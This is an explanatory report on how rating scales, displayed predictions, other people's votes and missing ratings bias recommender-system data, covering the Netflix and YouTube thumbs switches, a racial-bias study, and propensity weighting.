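Some of the differences between displays are uncertain. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the researchers estimated that the binary display reduced the shift by 0.36 stars compared with a precise number. The standard error was 0.17, so the result is only just statistically significant by the usual test. They were more certain that numeric displays increased the shift more than graphic ones, by 0.27 stars. Whether the display was precise or vague made no detectable difference.

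A second experiment makes the case for graphics less clear. This time the researchers varied both how the screen showed the prediction and how participants entered their own rating. The table again gives the difference between ratings after raised predictions and ratings after lowered ones.

| | Participant answers on a graphic scale | Participant answers with a number |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows a graphic prediction | 0.70 | 0.49 |
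| Screen shows a numeric prediction | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The prediction's pull on users' ratings was 0.22 stars stronger in the adjusted analysis when its format matched that of the rating scale. Whether the prediction was numeric or graphic made almost no difference by itself (0.06 stars, with a standard error of 0.11), so Adomavicius and colleagues describe the advantage of graphics as the less stable result. A platform that must show predictions would do better to show them in a different format from the scale on which users answer.

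The effect of matching formats also helps explain where the bias comes from. A displayed prediction could make people enjoy a joke more, or it could change only how they report their enjoyment. The format in which they enter the rating should not affect how much they enjoyed the joke, so at least part of the shift must occur when people turn an opinion into a rating, and that part is an error in the data.

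In *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, the same researchers proposed an alternative, an algorithm that adjusts each rating after it is submitted to remove the anchoring effect. This requires a record of what each user saw and an estimate of how strongly it influenced their rating, and the joke experiments suggest that this influence varies considerably between interfaces. It is simpler to hide the prediction until the user has submitted a rating.

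### Other people's votes

Many sites also show other people's ratings, which can influence a rater in the same way. The size of this influence is hard to measure on an ordinary site. A comment with several early upvotes often goes on to receive more, but that may be because it is a good comment.

Randomisation separates these two explanations. If researchers give a favourable first vote to comments chosen at random, those comments are on average no better than the rest, so any later difference in votes must come from the first vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in 2013.

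Researchers often call the influence of other people's ratings conformity bias. *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (2024) reports that people who see earlier ratings give ratings closer to them, even when the earlier ratings are artificial. The paper also cites a study of recommended science stories, in which users were more likely to vote for the stories they saw first and last, and being first helped much more than being last. On a site that sorts by votes, the two effects can reinforce each other, because a lucky early vote moves an item up the page, where it attracts more votes.

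Conformity pushes many people in the same direction, so unlike random noise it does not average out over thousands of votes.

### Why simple rescaling fails

A platform that changes its scale or imports ratings from another service has to convert ratings from one scale to another. The obvious method is to place each option at its proportional position between 0 and 1:

converted rating = (position of the option − 1) / (number of options − 1)

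Three stars out of five becomes 0.5, and so does the middle one of three faces.

Cosley and colleagues gave some support to this method. Ratings on their three scales correlated well with the members' original star ratings, and they suggested that sites could let people choose a scale and rescale the results. But ratings can correlate well even when their averages differ, and members gave higher average ratings on the thumbs scale and the −3 to +3 scale than with stars.

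*How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems* (Cena, Gena and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies, the first of which compared ratings of the same 1,199 films on five websites. After simple rescaling, the average was 0.69 on IMDb, which uses ten stars, and 0.57 on FilmCrave, which uses four stars with halves. The films' averages on the two sites had a correlation of 0.93, so films rated higher on one site were usually rated higher on the other. The difference in averages may not be due to the scale, because the sites have different users and FilmCrave's may be harder to please.

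The second study avoids this problem. Visitors to the Hecht Museum in Haifa carried a handheld guide that played presentations about the exhibits. The guide assigned each visitor one of five scales at random and required a rating after every presentation, so visitors could not choose what to rate. The researchers analysed 251 visits. Average ratings were highest with two faces, lower with three and lowest with five. Five faces and five stars gave similar averages, which suggests that the number of options mattered more than the pictures.

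Cena and colleagues interpret this as visitors becoming more critical when the scale has more options. But arithmetic could produce much of the same pattern even if opinions stayed the same. If everyone thinks a presentation deserves four out of five, the average on a five-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.75. If the only options are a sad face and a happy face, everyone chooses the happy one and the average is 1. Under either explanation, simple rescaling doesn't correctly convert ratings from one scale to another.

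In the third study, 266 people completed a conversion task. They thought of films they would give two, three and four stars out of five, then rated those films on eight other scales. The researchers fitted a straight line for each scale, with X as the rescaled star rating. For a choice between a sad and a happy face, it was

Y = 1.85X − 0.32

Since a sad face counts as 0 and a happy face as 1, Y estimates the share of people who choose the happy face. This is about 14% for a two-star film and 60% for a three-star film, but an impossible 107% for a four-star film, so a straight line is a poor way to convert stars into two options. A straight line works better for converting between long scales. On a scale from 0 to 100, it converts three stars to about 57, while simple rescaling would give 50.

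The lines also depend on who is rating and where. The website data and the conversion task give different formulas for converting ten stars into the six cinema-goer icons of a site called Filmeter. The formula from the website data turns a rescaled rating of 0.70 into 0.57, while the one from the conversion task leaves it at 0.70. On a scale of −1, 0 and +1, a two-star film came out at about 0.32 for Italian participants and 0.22 for Israelis. Cena and colleagues therefore recommend that each service fit a conversion to a sample of ratings from its own users, on its own kind of item, instead of using a universal formula. They also warn against comparing the prediction errors of recommenders that collect ratings on different scales.

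Peska and Balcar created their coarser ratings by simple rescaling. When their formula converts MovieLens ratings to two options, every three-star rating becomes positive, but in the conversion task about four in ten people would have chosen the sad face for a three-star film. Real thumbs are therefore less predictable than simulated ones, and the simulation probably underestimates what a platform loses by removing the stars.

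## What happened when platforms changed their rating scales

YouTube replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs in 2010, and Netflix did the same in 2017. These changes show how a scale affects people's willingness to rate in everyday use, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because both companies changed other things at the same time and published few figures.

### YouTube's five-star videos

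A graph in YouTube's 2009 blog post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* showed that the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars. The company concluded that people were using the stars as a seal of approval, and it asked readers whether thumbs would work better. In 2010, eWeek quoted a YouTube manager, Shiva Rajaraman, as saying that over 90% of videos had five stars and most of the rest had one.

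These figures count videos, not individual ratings, so a video rated by two of the uploader's friends counts as much as one with 100,000 ratings. Hunter Walk, who used to lead product work at YouTube, writes in *Blame Me For YouTube's 'Dislike' Option* (2021) that most individual votes were also for one or five stars, but he was writing from memory more than a decade later.

If people use only the two ends of a scale, removing the middle loses almost no information. Suppose nine ratings in ten are five stars and the tenth is one star. A five-star scale can carry up to 2.32 bits per rating, but ratings split this way carry at most 0.47 bits, the same as thumbs with that split.

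YouTube replaced stars with thumbs for all users in March 2010 as part of a redesign of the video page. *New video page launches for all users* (YouTube, 2010) also announced a list of "Videos I Liked", which gave people a personal reason to press the button. The announcement gave no figures on how many more people rated videos, so the case shows why a company might drop stars but not what effect the change had.

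### Netflix's test and its reasons

Netflix introduced five stars in 2001, when it rented DVDs by post and couldn't see whether anyone finished a film. Ratings were so important that the company tracked the share of new members who rated at least 50 films in their first two months. Gibson Biddle writes in *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization* that this share fell in 2011 because most members were streaming by then, and Netflix could see what they played and when they stopped.

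In 2016 Netflix tried thumbs on hundreds of thousands of members in an A/B test, where some users got thumbs and others kept stars. Variety reported that Todd Yellin, a vice-president of product, told journalists that thumbs collected 200% more ratings than stars. Netflix switched to thumbs in April 2017.

Netflix replaced stars with thumbs partly because members misunderstood the stars. The stars beside a film showed Netflix's prediction of how that member would rate it, but people who were used to shopping sites took them for an average of everyone's ratings. Cameron Johnson, who oversaw the change, gave this explanation in Business Insider's *Netflix has replaced its 5-star rating system with 'thumbs up, thumbs down'*. Members who thought their rating would barely change an average had little reason to give one.

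Johnson's other reason was that stars made people behave like critics, judging how good a programme was instead of how much they had enjoyed it. They might give a sitcom a low rating and then watch episode after episode. Yellin said that members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Netflix noticed this bias by comparing ratings with viewing, since repeated ratings can't reveal it.

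Viewing is an imperfect check on a rating scale. People may put on a silly film because they are tired, or leave it running while they cook, and few want to watch a war documentary twice. Johnson said, without giving a figure, that thumbs matched what people played better than stars did. If he is right, thumbs predict viewing better, but stars may have recorded something else that members cared about.

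### Three times as many ratings, or twice

An increase of 200% means three times as many ratings, but Biddle remembers a smaller gain. Moore, in *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings*, quotes him as writing that thumbs collected "twice as many ratings". People often confuse "200% more" with "200% as many", and either figure could be the result of that mistake.

The larger figure has better support. Netflix's official announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, gives a 200% increase in ratings, and both Yellin and Johnson repeated it in public. Biddle had left the company well before the test. But the announcement leaves out how long Netflix counted ratings and whether more people rated or the same people rated more. Some of the increase may have been temporary, caused by curiosity about a new button.

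Both figures are far above the 6% gain in Sparling and Sen's survey, partly because the survey left little room for growth. Participants already rated 69.5% of items with stars, so even rating every item with thumbs would have been only a 44% increase. On a streaming service, most viewing probably ends without a rating, which leaves room for the number of ratings to triple.

### What changed along with the scale

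Members who received thumbs had a shorter scale, and a thumbs down also removed the title from their homepage. Subscribers had been requesting this, according to Johnson. Someone tired of seeing the same film recommended every evening now had a practical reason to press thumbs down. That press counts as a rating even if the member never watched the film.

Netflix also replaced the predicted stars it displayed with a match percentage, its estimate of how well a title suited the member. Business Insider's *Netflix will kill its 5-star rating system in favor of 'thumbs-up, thumbs-down'* describes the thumbs and the percentage as two methods Netflix had been trying out before it adopted both. The official announcement does not make clear whether members in the thumbs test also saw percentages. Johnson thought the percentage reinforced the message that the recommendations were personal.

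The two former colleagues also explain the increase differently. Biddle thinks that choosing between three, four and five stars makes people think too hard, so they move on without rating. Johnson thinks that people who see thumbs understand that they are teaching the system their own taste. Sparling and Sen found no reliable difference in effort between thumbs and stars, which favours Johnson's explanation. But a small effort may matter more to someone who is tired after a film.

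A test with four groups could separate the explanations. Two groups would rate with stars and two with thumbs, and one group of each kind would see a clear message that ratings improve only their own recommendations. If stars with the message did as well as thumbs, the number of options would hardly matter. Without such a test, the 200% gain can be credited only to all the changes together, and a company that copied only the thumbs could gain much less.

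As a side benefit, the new display probably made members' ratings less dependent on the system's predictions. When Adomavicius and colleagues had people rate jokes, predictions influenced the ratings more if they were in the same format as the rating scale. Netflix used to show predicted stars and collect star ratings, but now it shows a percentage and members rate with thumbs, so the formats no longer match.

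### How many thumbs replace a star rating

A thumb carries less information than a star rating, so getting more ratings by switching to thumbs helps only if the increase makes up for that loss. Kluver and colleagues estimate that the break-even point is about 1.9 thumbs for each star rating.

The table starts from 100 star ratings and applies the two accounts of Netflix's test.

| Ratings collected | Bits per rating | Total bits |
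|---|---|---|
| 100 star ratings | 0.81 | 81 |
| 200 thumbs (Biddle's figure) | 0.42 | 84 |
| 300 thumbs (Netflix's figure) | 0.42 | 126 |

On Biddle's figure the switch was a tie. On Netflix's own, it increased the information by more than half.

The calculation takes its bits-per-rating figures from MovieLens, whose members are film enthusiasts, and applies them to Netflix. It also assumes that Netflix's five-star scale carries as much information as a scale of ten half-stars. That is plausible because a six-point scale did about as well as a ten-point one in the same estimates, but nobody measured a five-point scale. If a five-star rating carried only 0.7 bits, the break-even point would fall to about 1.7. The MovieLens figures are also lower bounds on the information in each rating, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 1.9.

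How evenly people use the two thumbs makes a bigger difference. If 95% of thumbs on a service are up, each can carry at most 0.29 bits, even if nobody ever presses the wrong one. Then 300 thumbs would provide no more than 86 bits, barely above the 81 from stars. But the same users would probably also give mostly high star ratings, which would lower the 81 too, so thumbs would provide somewhere between about as much information as stars and clearly more.

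Adding up bits also treats every rating as new information. A member's fifth thumbs up for a comedy with the same actor reveals little, while the first few ratings from someone who had never rated anything reveal a lot. We can't tell from Netflix's total which kind of rating it gained.

Finally, this calculation counts a bit about quality the same as a bit about enjoyment. If Johnson is right that stars recorded people's opinions as critics, some of the 81 bits are about quality rather than enjoyment, and thumbs have a larger advantage for a company that wants to predict enjoyment. For a member who wants help finding excellent films, the comparison may shift toward stars.

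In 2022 Netflix restored some of the lost detail by adding a third option, a double thumbs up, which separates titles members loved from those they liked. Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* explained that members' feelings could "go beyond a simple like or dislike", and gave the example of someone who loved *Bridgerton* and might then see more programmes with its cast or from its production company. The addition also suggests that having too many options was not the only problem with stars.

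None of this shows that recommendations improved. Yellin said Netflix had made ratings less important because behaviour was a more useful signal, so even a large increase in the number of ratings may have changed the recommendations only slightly.

### Ratings that inform other people

Netflix's argument for thumbs depends on the purpose of its ratings, which is mainly to train the recommendations of the person who gives them. A rating on a shopping site goes into an average that other customers read before they buy, and the reviewer may get nothing beyond the satisfaction of having helped. Netflix drew this contrast when it explained why its members had misread the stars.

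This difference helps explain why shopping sites kept stars. Their customers already understand what an average star rating is, so the sites avoid the confusion Netflix faced. Reviewers can also act as critics, because someone choosing a blender wants to know whether it is good, not whether the reviewer has used it often. In RetailWire's trade discussion *Should retailers ditch five-star ratings?*, the customer-service writer Shep Hyken said that shoppers use ratings to make decisions.

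Thumbs would also summarise buyers' opinions differently. Suppose ten buyers all find blender A decent and give it four stars, while nine buyers of blender B give it five and the tenth, whose motor burned out, gives it one. Blender B has the higher star average, 4.6 to 4.0, but if everyone who gave four or five stars gave a thumbs up instead, blender A would have the higher approval rate, 100% to 90%.

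| | Average stars | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|---|
| Blender A | 4.0 | 100% |
| Blender B | 4.6 | 90% |

B ranks first by stars, but A ranks first by thumbs. Thumbs show how many buyers were satisfied, and stars also reflect how satisfied they were. With thousands of buyers, the share of thumbs up becomes very precise, but it still doesn't measure how strongly they felt.

A shop that switched from stars to thumbs would also have to deal with its old ratings. Netflix could keep using members' past stars out of sight inside its system, but a shop has to display comparable scores for a kettle with ten years of stars and a kettle with a month of thumbs. There is no reliable formula for converting between the two.

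Shoppers may still trust star ratings too much. *Navigating by the Stars* compared Amazon ratings for 1,280 products with prices, a survey of brand reputation and quality scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. Consumers believed that ratings reflected value, meaning quality minus price, but the researchers found that this belief didn't match reality. Shopping sites may therefore have kept stars because they are familiar and easy to read, whether or not they measure quality well.

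YouTube's dislike button served both purposes. Walk had fought to keep it in 2010 so that viewers could warn each other, for instance when a company uploaded an advertisement in place of the clip it had promised. But a public count also gives people a reason to press the button even if they don't care about their own recommendations. Groups organised to drive up dislikes on particular videos, and small channels suffered disproportionately.

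In 2021 YouTube tested hiding the dislike count and found that dislike attacks declined. It then made the counts private everywhere but kept the button so that viewers could adjust their recommendations. YouTube acknowledged that some viewers had used the count to decide what to watch, and those viewers lost a useful warning. Walk, who had once insisted on showing the count, wrote that YouTube was right to remove it.

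In June 2026 YouTube went further on Shorts, its short vertical videos, replacing the thumbs up with a heart and removing the dislike button. It explained that a dislike could mean anything from poor sound to a difference in taste. Viewers can choose "Not Interested" instead, and YouTube then asks them why. Gadget Hacks reports that YouTube tested the wording in December 2025, showing some viewers a thumbs-down labelled "Dislike" and others the same icon labelled "Not Interested". Unlike Netflix's test, this one separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the scale. YouTube said its experiments had made it easier for people to give specific feedback, but PPC Land points out that it didn't disclose their size or length.

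### Thumbs and racial bias on a home-services platform

The best-documented change of scale took place on a platform where customers in the United States and Canada hire people for jobs around the house. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles analysed it in *Nature* in 2025. Ratings affected workers' pay, so even a small bias among customers could lower someone's earnings.

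The data cover 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that white workers averaged 4.79 stars under the five-star scale and non-white workers 4.72. The gap looks small because most ratings were five stars. According to Customer Experience Dive, white workers received five stars on 86.9% of ratings and non-white workers on 83.4%. Non-white workers were therefore about 27% more likely to receive fewer than five stars (16.6% of ratings against 13.1%). They earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned.

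Then the platform replaced stars with thumbs without announcing it. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that the researchers no longer found racial differences in either ratings or income after the switch. Customers and workers couldn't change their behaviour in advance, which makes the before-and-after comparison more convincing. But the switch wasn't randomised. Everyone got thumbs at the same time, so anything else that changed then could have contributed.

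Part of the improvement comes from having only two options. A customer who would have given a white worker five stars and an equally good non-white worker four can give both a thumbs up, so the ratings no longer record the bias, but they also no longer record small differences in skill. The researchers accept that thumbs lose detail, but argue that the detail was mostly illusory on a scale where 85% of ratings were already five stars and customers had no shared idea of what four meant. That seems right for deciding pay, where an unexplained fraction of a star could cost someone 9% of their income, but it is less persuasive when a customer is trying to choose between two good plumbers.

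The researchers also ran preregistered online experiments in which participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers. Participants also answered questions about what psychologists call modern racism, a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. On the five-star scale, people who showed more of this reluctance were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. With thumbs, this reluctance had less influence on ratings.

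In one version, participants kept the five stars but were told to focus only on whether the work was good or bad. Those with stronger racist beliefs then rated non-white workers more favourably than similar people who had not been told this. Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings* reports that DeCelles found this result the most interesting because it shows that a platform can change how people use a scale without changing the scale. The result doesn't quite settle whether people judged more fairly, though. They may have started giving five stars to all good work, which would hide a small prejudice just as thumbs do.

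The workers in the study were all men, and the researchers call for replications with women and in other settings, such as offices and schools. To keep some detail, they propose that a platform could ask several specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker arrived on time, instead of one general question. DeCelles has also suggested that customers could give more detailed feedback separately, with no effect on the worker's pay, according to the Rotman Insights Hub.

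## What rating logs show about who rates and what goes unrated

A platform never receives most of the ratings people could give, whatever scale it uses. The data Netflix released for its prize competition cover about 480,000 customers and 17,770 films, and 99% of the possible ratings are missing (Koren, 2010, *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*). The gaps would do little harm if the missing ratings resembled the ones Netflix had. A company can't check this from its log alone, because the log contains only the ratings people chose to give.

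### Randomly chosen songs on Yahoo! radio

LaunchCast was a Yahoo! internet radio service whose listeners could rate songs from one to five stars to influence what it played. In August and September 2006, researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, and provided a 30-second clip of each song. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) report the results in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. Of the 35,786 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs from the pool while using the radio, which let them compare ratings of random songs with ratings the same people had volunteered.

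*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) describes the ratings that 2,361 LaunchCast users gave to songs they chose and to songs picked at random. One star was the most common rating in both sets. Five stars came second among the chosen songs, but among the random songs each higher rating was rarer than the one below it. Four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs than among the chosen ones.

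In about 1,700 cases, a participant had rated the same song both in the survey and on the radio, and the two ratings agreed well, which suggests that people weren't simply harsher in the survey. But this check covers only songs that listeners already knew, and 30 seconds may not be enough to judge an unfamiliar one. Ratings from another music service, Piki, make the low scores more believable. Piki gives its users an incentive to rate according to their real taste, and *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021) reports that 61% of their ratings were dislikes, although Piki had picked two-thirds of the songs to suit the user.

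In the Yahoo! study, 65% of participants also said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. For each level of liking, the table shows how many said they rate songs "very often" and an estimate of how often listeners had actually rated songs from the pool. Marlin and colleagues calculated these estimates from the random and earlier ratings of 400 participants. The comparison depends on the assumption that "hate" corresponds to one star and "love" to five.

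| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated share of such songs they had rated |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64.2% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 72.6% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 93.9% | 22.5% |

The two columns differ so much because the survey asked about songs that people hear, while the estimates cover the whole pool, including songs LaunchCast never played for them. LaunchCast tried not to play songs a listener would hate, so they never had the chance to rate most of those songs. Listeners were about 16 times as likely to have rated a song they would give five stars as one they would give one star. One-star ratings were still the most common in the log, because listeners disliked so many of the songs.

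Marlin, Zemel and colleagues point out in *Recommender Systems* that rating was a listener's only way to control the station, which explains the dip for neutral songs. Rating was worth the effort for a song the listener wanted to hear again or never hear again, but not for one they didn't mind.

### Why the usual test misses the problem

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on that value or on any other missing value (Marlin and Zemel, 2009, *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*). The name is misleading, because the gaps can follow a pattern as long as it depends only on data the platform has. Suppose a listener gives a jazz song five stars, and the radio then plays her more jazz, which she also rates. Her first rating, which led to the others, is in the log, so the condition can hold. It fails if she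 doesn't rate songs that bore her.

Most methods for predicting ratings, and the usual test of those methods, assume that missing ratings are missing at random. In the test, developers hide some of the ratings they have collected, train the system on the rest and measure how well it predicts the hidden ones. Marlin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people rate only the items they would give five stars. A system trained on these ratings learns to predict five stars for everything. The hidden ratings are all five stars too, so its measured error is zero. If people would give every unrated item one star, its predictions for those items are off by four stars, the largest possible error.

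The LaunchCast data show a milder version of this. A standard model trained on volunteered ratings was off by an average of 1.21 stars on the random songs. The error fell to 0.71 when Marlin and colleagues added the estimated chances of rating from the table above. Making the standard model more complex helped it fit the volunteered ratings but slightly increased its error on the random ones, so a developer without random ratings could easily have chosen the worse version.

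The usual test, which measures error only on the ratings collected, can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues showed this in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) with a simulation based on MovieLens, in which viewers were 64 times as likely to rate a four- or five-star film as a one-star film. One artificial recommender mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The first had a true average error of 0.102 stars, and the second 0.026. On the collected ratings alone, their errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the first appeared far more accurate.

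### Weighting the ratings that people do give

A platform can correct for missing ratings if it knows how likely people are to rate each item. The chance that a rating enters the log is its propensity, and inverse propensity weighting counts each logged rating in proportion to 1 divided by its propensity. A rating with a 5% chance of being logged counts 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for similar ratings that nobody gave.

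The table shows a viewer who would give 20 films five stars and 80 films two stars, but is ten times as likely to rate a film she likes as one she doesn't.

| | Liked films (5 stars) | Disliked films (2 stars) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films | 20 | 80 | 2.60 |
| Chance that she rates each one | 50% | 5% | |
| Ratings in the log | 10 | 4 | 4.14 |
| Weight of each rating | 2 | 20 | |
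| Ratings after weighting | 20 | 80 | 2.60 |

The unweighted average suggests that she loves most films. The weighted average is

Σ (rating / propensity) ÷ Σ (1 / propensity) = (10 × 5 × 2 + 4 × 2 × 20) ÷ (10 × 2 + 4 × 20) = 2.60

The same weights can also correct measurements of prediction error. In the simulation by Schnabel and colleagues, the weighted error measurements for both recommenders matched the true values on average. A system can also use the weights in training, so that a mistake on a rarely rated kind of item counts more. Researchers have since applied the same correction to logs of conversations with AI assistants.

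On the LaunchCast data, weighted training reduced the root mean squared error on random songs from 1.38 to 0.99 stars. In a second test, 290 paid workers shopped for a coat in a mock online store, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error there only from 1.10 to 1.05. The shoppers' choices may have caused less bias, or the researchers may have estimated the propensities less accurately.

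Estimating propensities is the hard part. For the viewer in the table, the chance that she rates a film she likes is

(share of her ratings that are likes × share of films she rated) ÷ share of all films she would like

= (10/14 × 14/100) ÷ 20/100 = 50%

The log supplies the first two quantities but not the third, which requires ratings of randomly chosen films. For LaunchCast, Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate it. They had no such sample for the coats, so they predicted the propensities from facts such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. This works only if those facts account for the link between liking a coat and rating it.

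Errors in the propensities cause errors in the corrected average. If the platform estimates that the viewer rates 10% of the films she dislikes when she actually rates 5%, each of those ratings gets half the weight it should and the corrected average is 3.0. That is still much closer to the truth than the uncorrected 4.14. In the simulations, too, weighting with rough propensities never did worse than no weighting.

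Very small propensities cause a different problem, because a single rating can change the estimate sharply. Suppose the viewer rates only 1% of the films she dislikes. There is then a 45% chance that she has rated none of the 80, in which case the corrected average is 5.0 because there are no low ratings to weight. If she has rated one of them, that rating counts 100 times and the average drops to 2.5. Engineers can cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. If people never rate what they dislike, the propensity is zero and weighting can't correct the bias.

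Recent work tries to relax these requirements. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) corrects for several causes of selection together, since popular items and well-liked items both attract extra ratings. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026) tests models that learn the pattern of missing ratings from volunteered LaunchCast ratings alone. All the models it compares produced an overall distribution closer to the random ratings than to the volunteered ones they learned from. This is encouraging for platforms without a random sample, although checking the result required one. A model can get the overall distribution right and still be wrong about which songs a person would like.

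### Why product reviews form a J

In a shop, people usually pay for an item before they review it, which makes the reviewers a more selective group. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected Amazon reviews of nearly 80,000 books, DVDs and videos. Between 72% and 78% of the reviews in each category gave four or five stars. A typical product had many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between, so a chart of its ratings looks roughly like a J. Even products that averaged three stars tended to have this shape, so a middling average usually reflects disagreement rather than a shared view that the product is mediocre.

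Hu and colleagues propose two causes. People buy what they expect to like, so those who would dislike a product seldom review it, which raises the average rating. Among buyers, those with strong feelings are more likely to write a review, which leaves few ratings in the middle of the scale.

To test this, they gave the music album *Mr. A-Z* to 66 students and asked all of them to review it. Sixty did.

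| | Students | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| Five stars | 3% | Almost half |
| One star | 7% | 17% |

More than 90% of the students gave two, three or four stars. The more strongly students felt about their review, the more willing they said they were to post it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62), which supports the second cause.

The experiment can't show how much each cause contributes because the students, unlike Amazon's reviewers, had not chosen the album and had to review it. Hu and colleagues suggest requiring people who chose to buy a product to review it. Differences between their reviews and voluntary ones would then come from who bothers to write. The study also used only one album, and students may judge music differently from the people who buy it.

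Buyers' extra enthusiasm misleads someone who wants to know how the general public would like an album. But a shopper who already likes the singer resembles the people who bought it, so their average may predict her opinion better than the students' would. The shortage of moderate ratings is a clearer flaw, because it hides the many buyers who thought the product was all right.

The same pattern appears on platforms other than Amazon. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2018) draws on more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. According to Columbia Business School's summary, many reviews were extreme and most of them were positive. YouTube's rows of five-star videos probably had similar causes. On LaunchCast, by contrast, one star was the most common rating even among songs people chose to rate. A low rating there kept a bad song off the listener's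 station, whereas complaining about a blender does little for someone who has already bought it.

### Generous and harsh raters

The usual way to correct for generous and harsh raters is to estimate how far each person's ratings lie above or below the average. Koren gives the example of a critical viewer, Joe, who rates films 0.3 stars lower than other people do. If the average rating is 3.7 and *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, the first guess at Joe's rating is

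3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9

The system then adjusts this guess for Joe's particular tastes.

A simpler method is to subtract each person's average from their ratings. If Ana gives three films 5, 4 and 3 stars and Ben gives them 4, 3 and 2, both sets become +1, 0 and −1, and their agreement is obvious.

Subtracting each person's average from their ratings makes sense if a high average reflects generosity, but it can also come from choosing well. Suppose Ana watches only films that her friends recommend, and gives them all five stars because she loves them. Ben watches whatever is on and gives everything three stars. Subtracting their averages turns every rating into zero, so the scores no longer show that Ana enjoyed her films more than Ben enjoyed his. The same happens with people who rate only their favourites. The adjusted scores can show what a person would enjoy more than the rest of the catalogue,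 but not whether they would enjoy anything in it.

Koren's method avoids some of this by estimating the offsets of people and films together. If Ana has rated films that everybody rates highly, the model attributes her high scores to the films and not to her generosity. The method also keeps a person's offset small until there are enough ratings to justify a larger one. But if Ana is unusually good at finding films that suit her, the model may still count part of her enjoyment as generosity.

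People can also use more or less of a scale when the number of options is the same. IMDb users rate films from 1 to 10, and users of the film diary site Letterboxd give half a star to five stars in half-star steps, so both scales have ten options and a 7 is in the same position as three and a half stars. But a Letterboxd user who thinks in whole stars may save the halves for hard cases and so use mainly five of the ten options, while on IMDb a 7 is as ordinary as a 6 or an 8. Anyone combining the two sites' ratings could match them by rank instead of position, so that the top tenth on one site corresponds to the top tenth on the other. This assumes that both groups rate equally good films, which may not be true because people choose what to watch and rate.

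### Standards that change over time

A person's own standards can also shift, sometimes within days. In the Netflix data, a customer's ratings from a single day tended to cluster around one value. Koren suggests this could reflect the customer's mood, comparisons between films rated in the same session, or someone else in the household using the account. As a result, someone who rates 20 films in one evening may rate all 20 too high.

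A model with fixed offsets for customers and films, and no information about individual taste, had an error of 0.980 stars. When Koren allowed for these shifts by letting the offsets and the customers' use of the scale change over time, the error fell to 0.956, close to the 0.951 of Netflix's own recommender. The daily adjustments can't predict a customer's future mood, but they reduce the effect of one day's good mood on the model's estimate of lasting preferences.

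The average rating across Netflix also rose suddenly in early 2004, from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren found the same rise among people who had been rating films since before 2003, which suggests that it wasn't caused by new customers being less critical. He then used his model to separate the general level of ratings from how well films matched the people who rated them. The match began to improve steadily in early 2004, which fits with better recommendations. The general level jumped once at about the same time. Koren's guess was that Netflix may have changed the descriptions beside its stars, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it".

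Better matching can raise the average rating even if the films and raters stay the same, because people see fewer films they would have rated low. Koren found a similar effect for older films, which received higher ratings than new ones. In his model, the difference came mainly from a better match between viewer and film, not from older films being better. People may watch a new release because everyone is talking about it, but pick a ten-year-old film more carefully.

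When the general level of ratings jumps, the same opinion produces a different number. A film rated mostly in 2003 would look worse than an equally good film rated mostly in 2005, unless the system adjusts for the date.

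## What clicks, viewing time and skips reveal

People rate only what they feel like rating, but a streaming service records everything they play, so its logs cover the many users who never rate anything. Engineers have to decide what a play or a click implies about someone's taste before they can train a system on it.

### Preference and confidence

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* introduced a widely used method for inferring preferences from behaviour. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) had four weeks of channel records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, but no ratings. For each viewer and programme, they calculated r, the time watched divided by the programme's length. Someone who watched 70% of a film has an r of 0.7, and someone who watched it twice has an r of 2.

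They argued against treating r as a rating. A viewer may watch her favourite film once and a series she quite likes every week. More viewing makes it more certain that she likes a programme, but it doesn't mean she likes it more. They therefore split r into two quantities:

preference p = 1 if r > 0, and 0 if r = 0

confidence c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and a value of 40 worked well. A programme the viewer never watched gets a preference of 0 with the lowest possible confidence, because she may not have known about it or may have been out when it was on.

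The system learns a short list of numbers for each viewer and each programme. Its prediction is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training tries to minimise the total penalty over every combination of viewer and programme, along with a term that keeps the learned numbers small. The penalty for one combination is

c × (p − prediction)²

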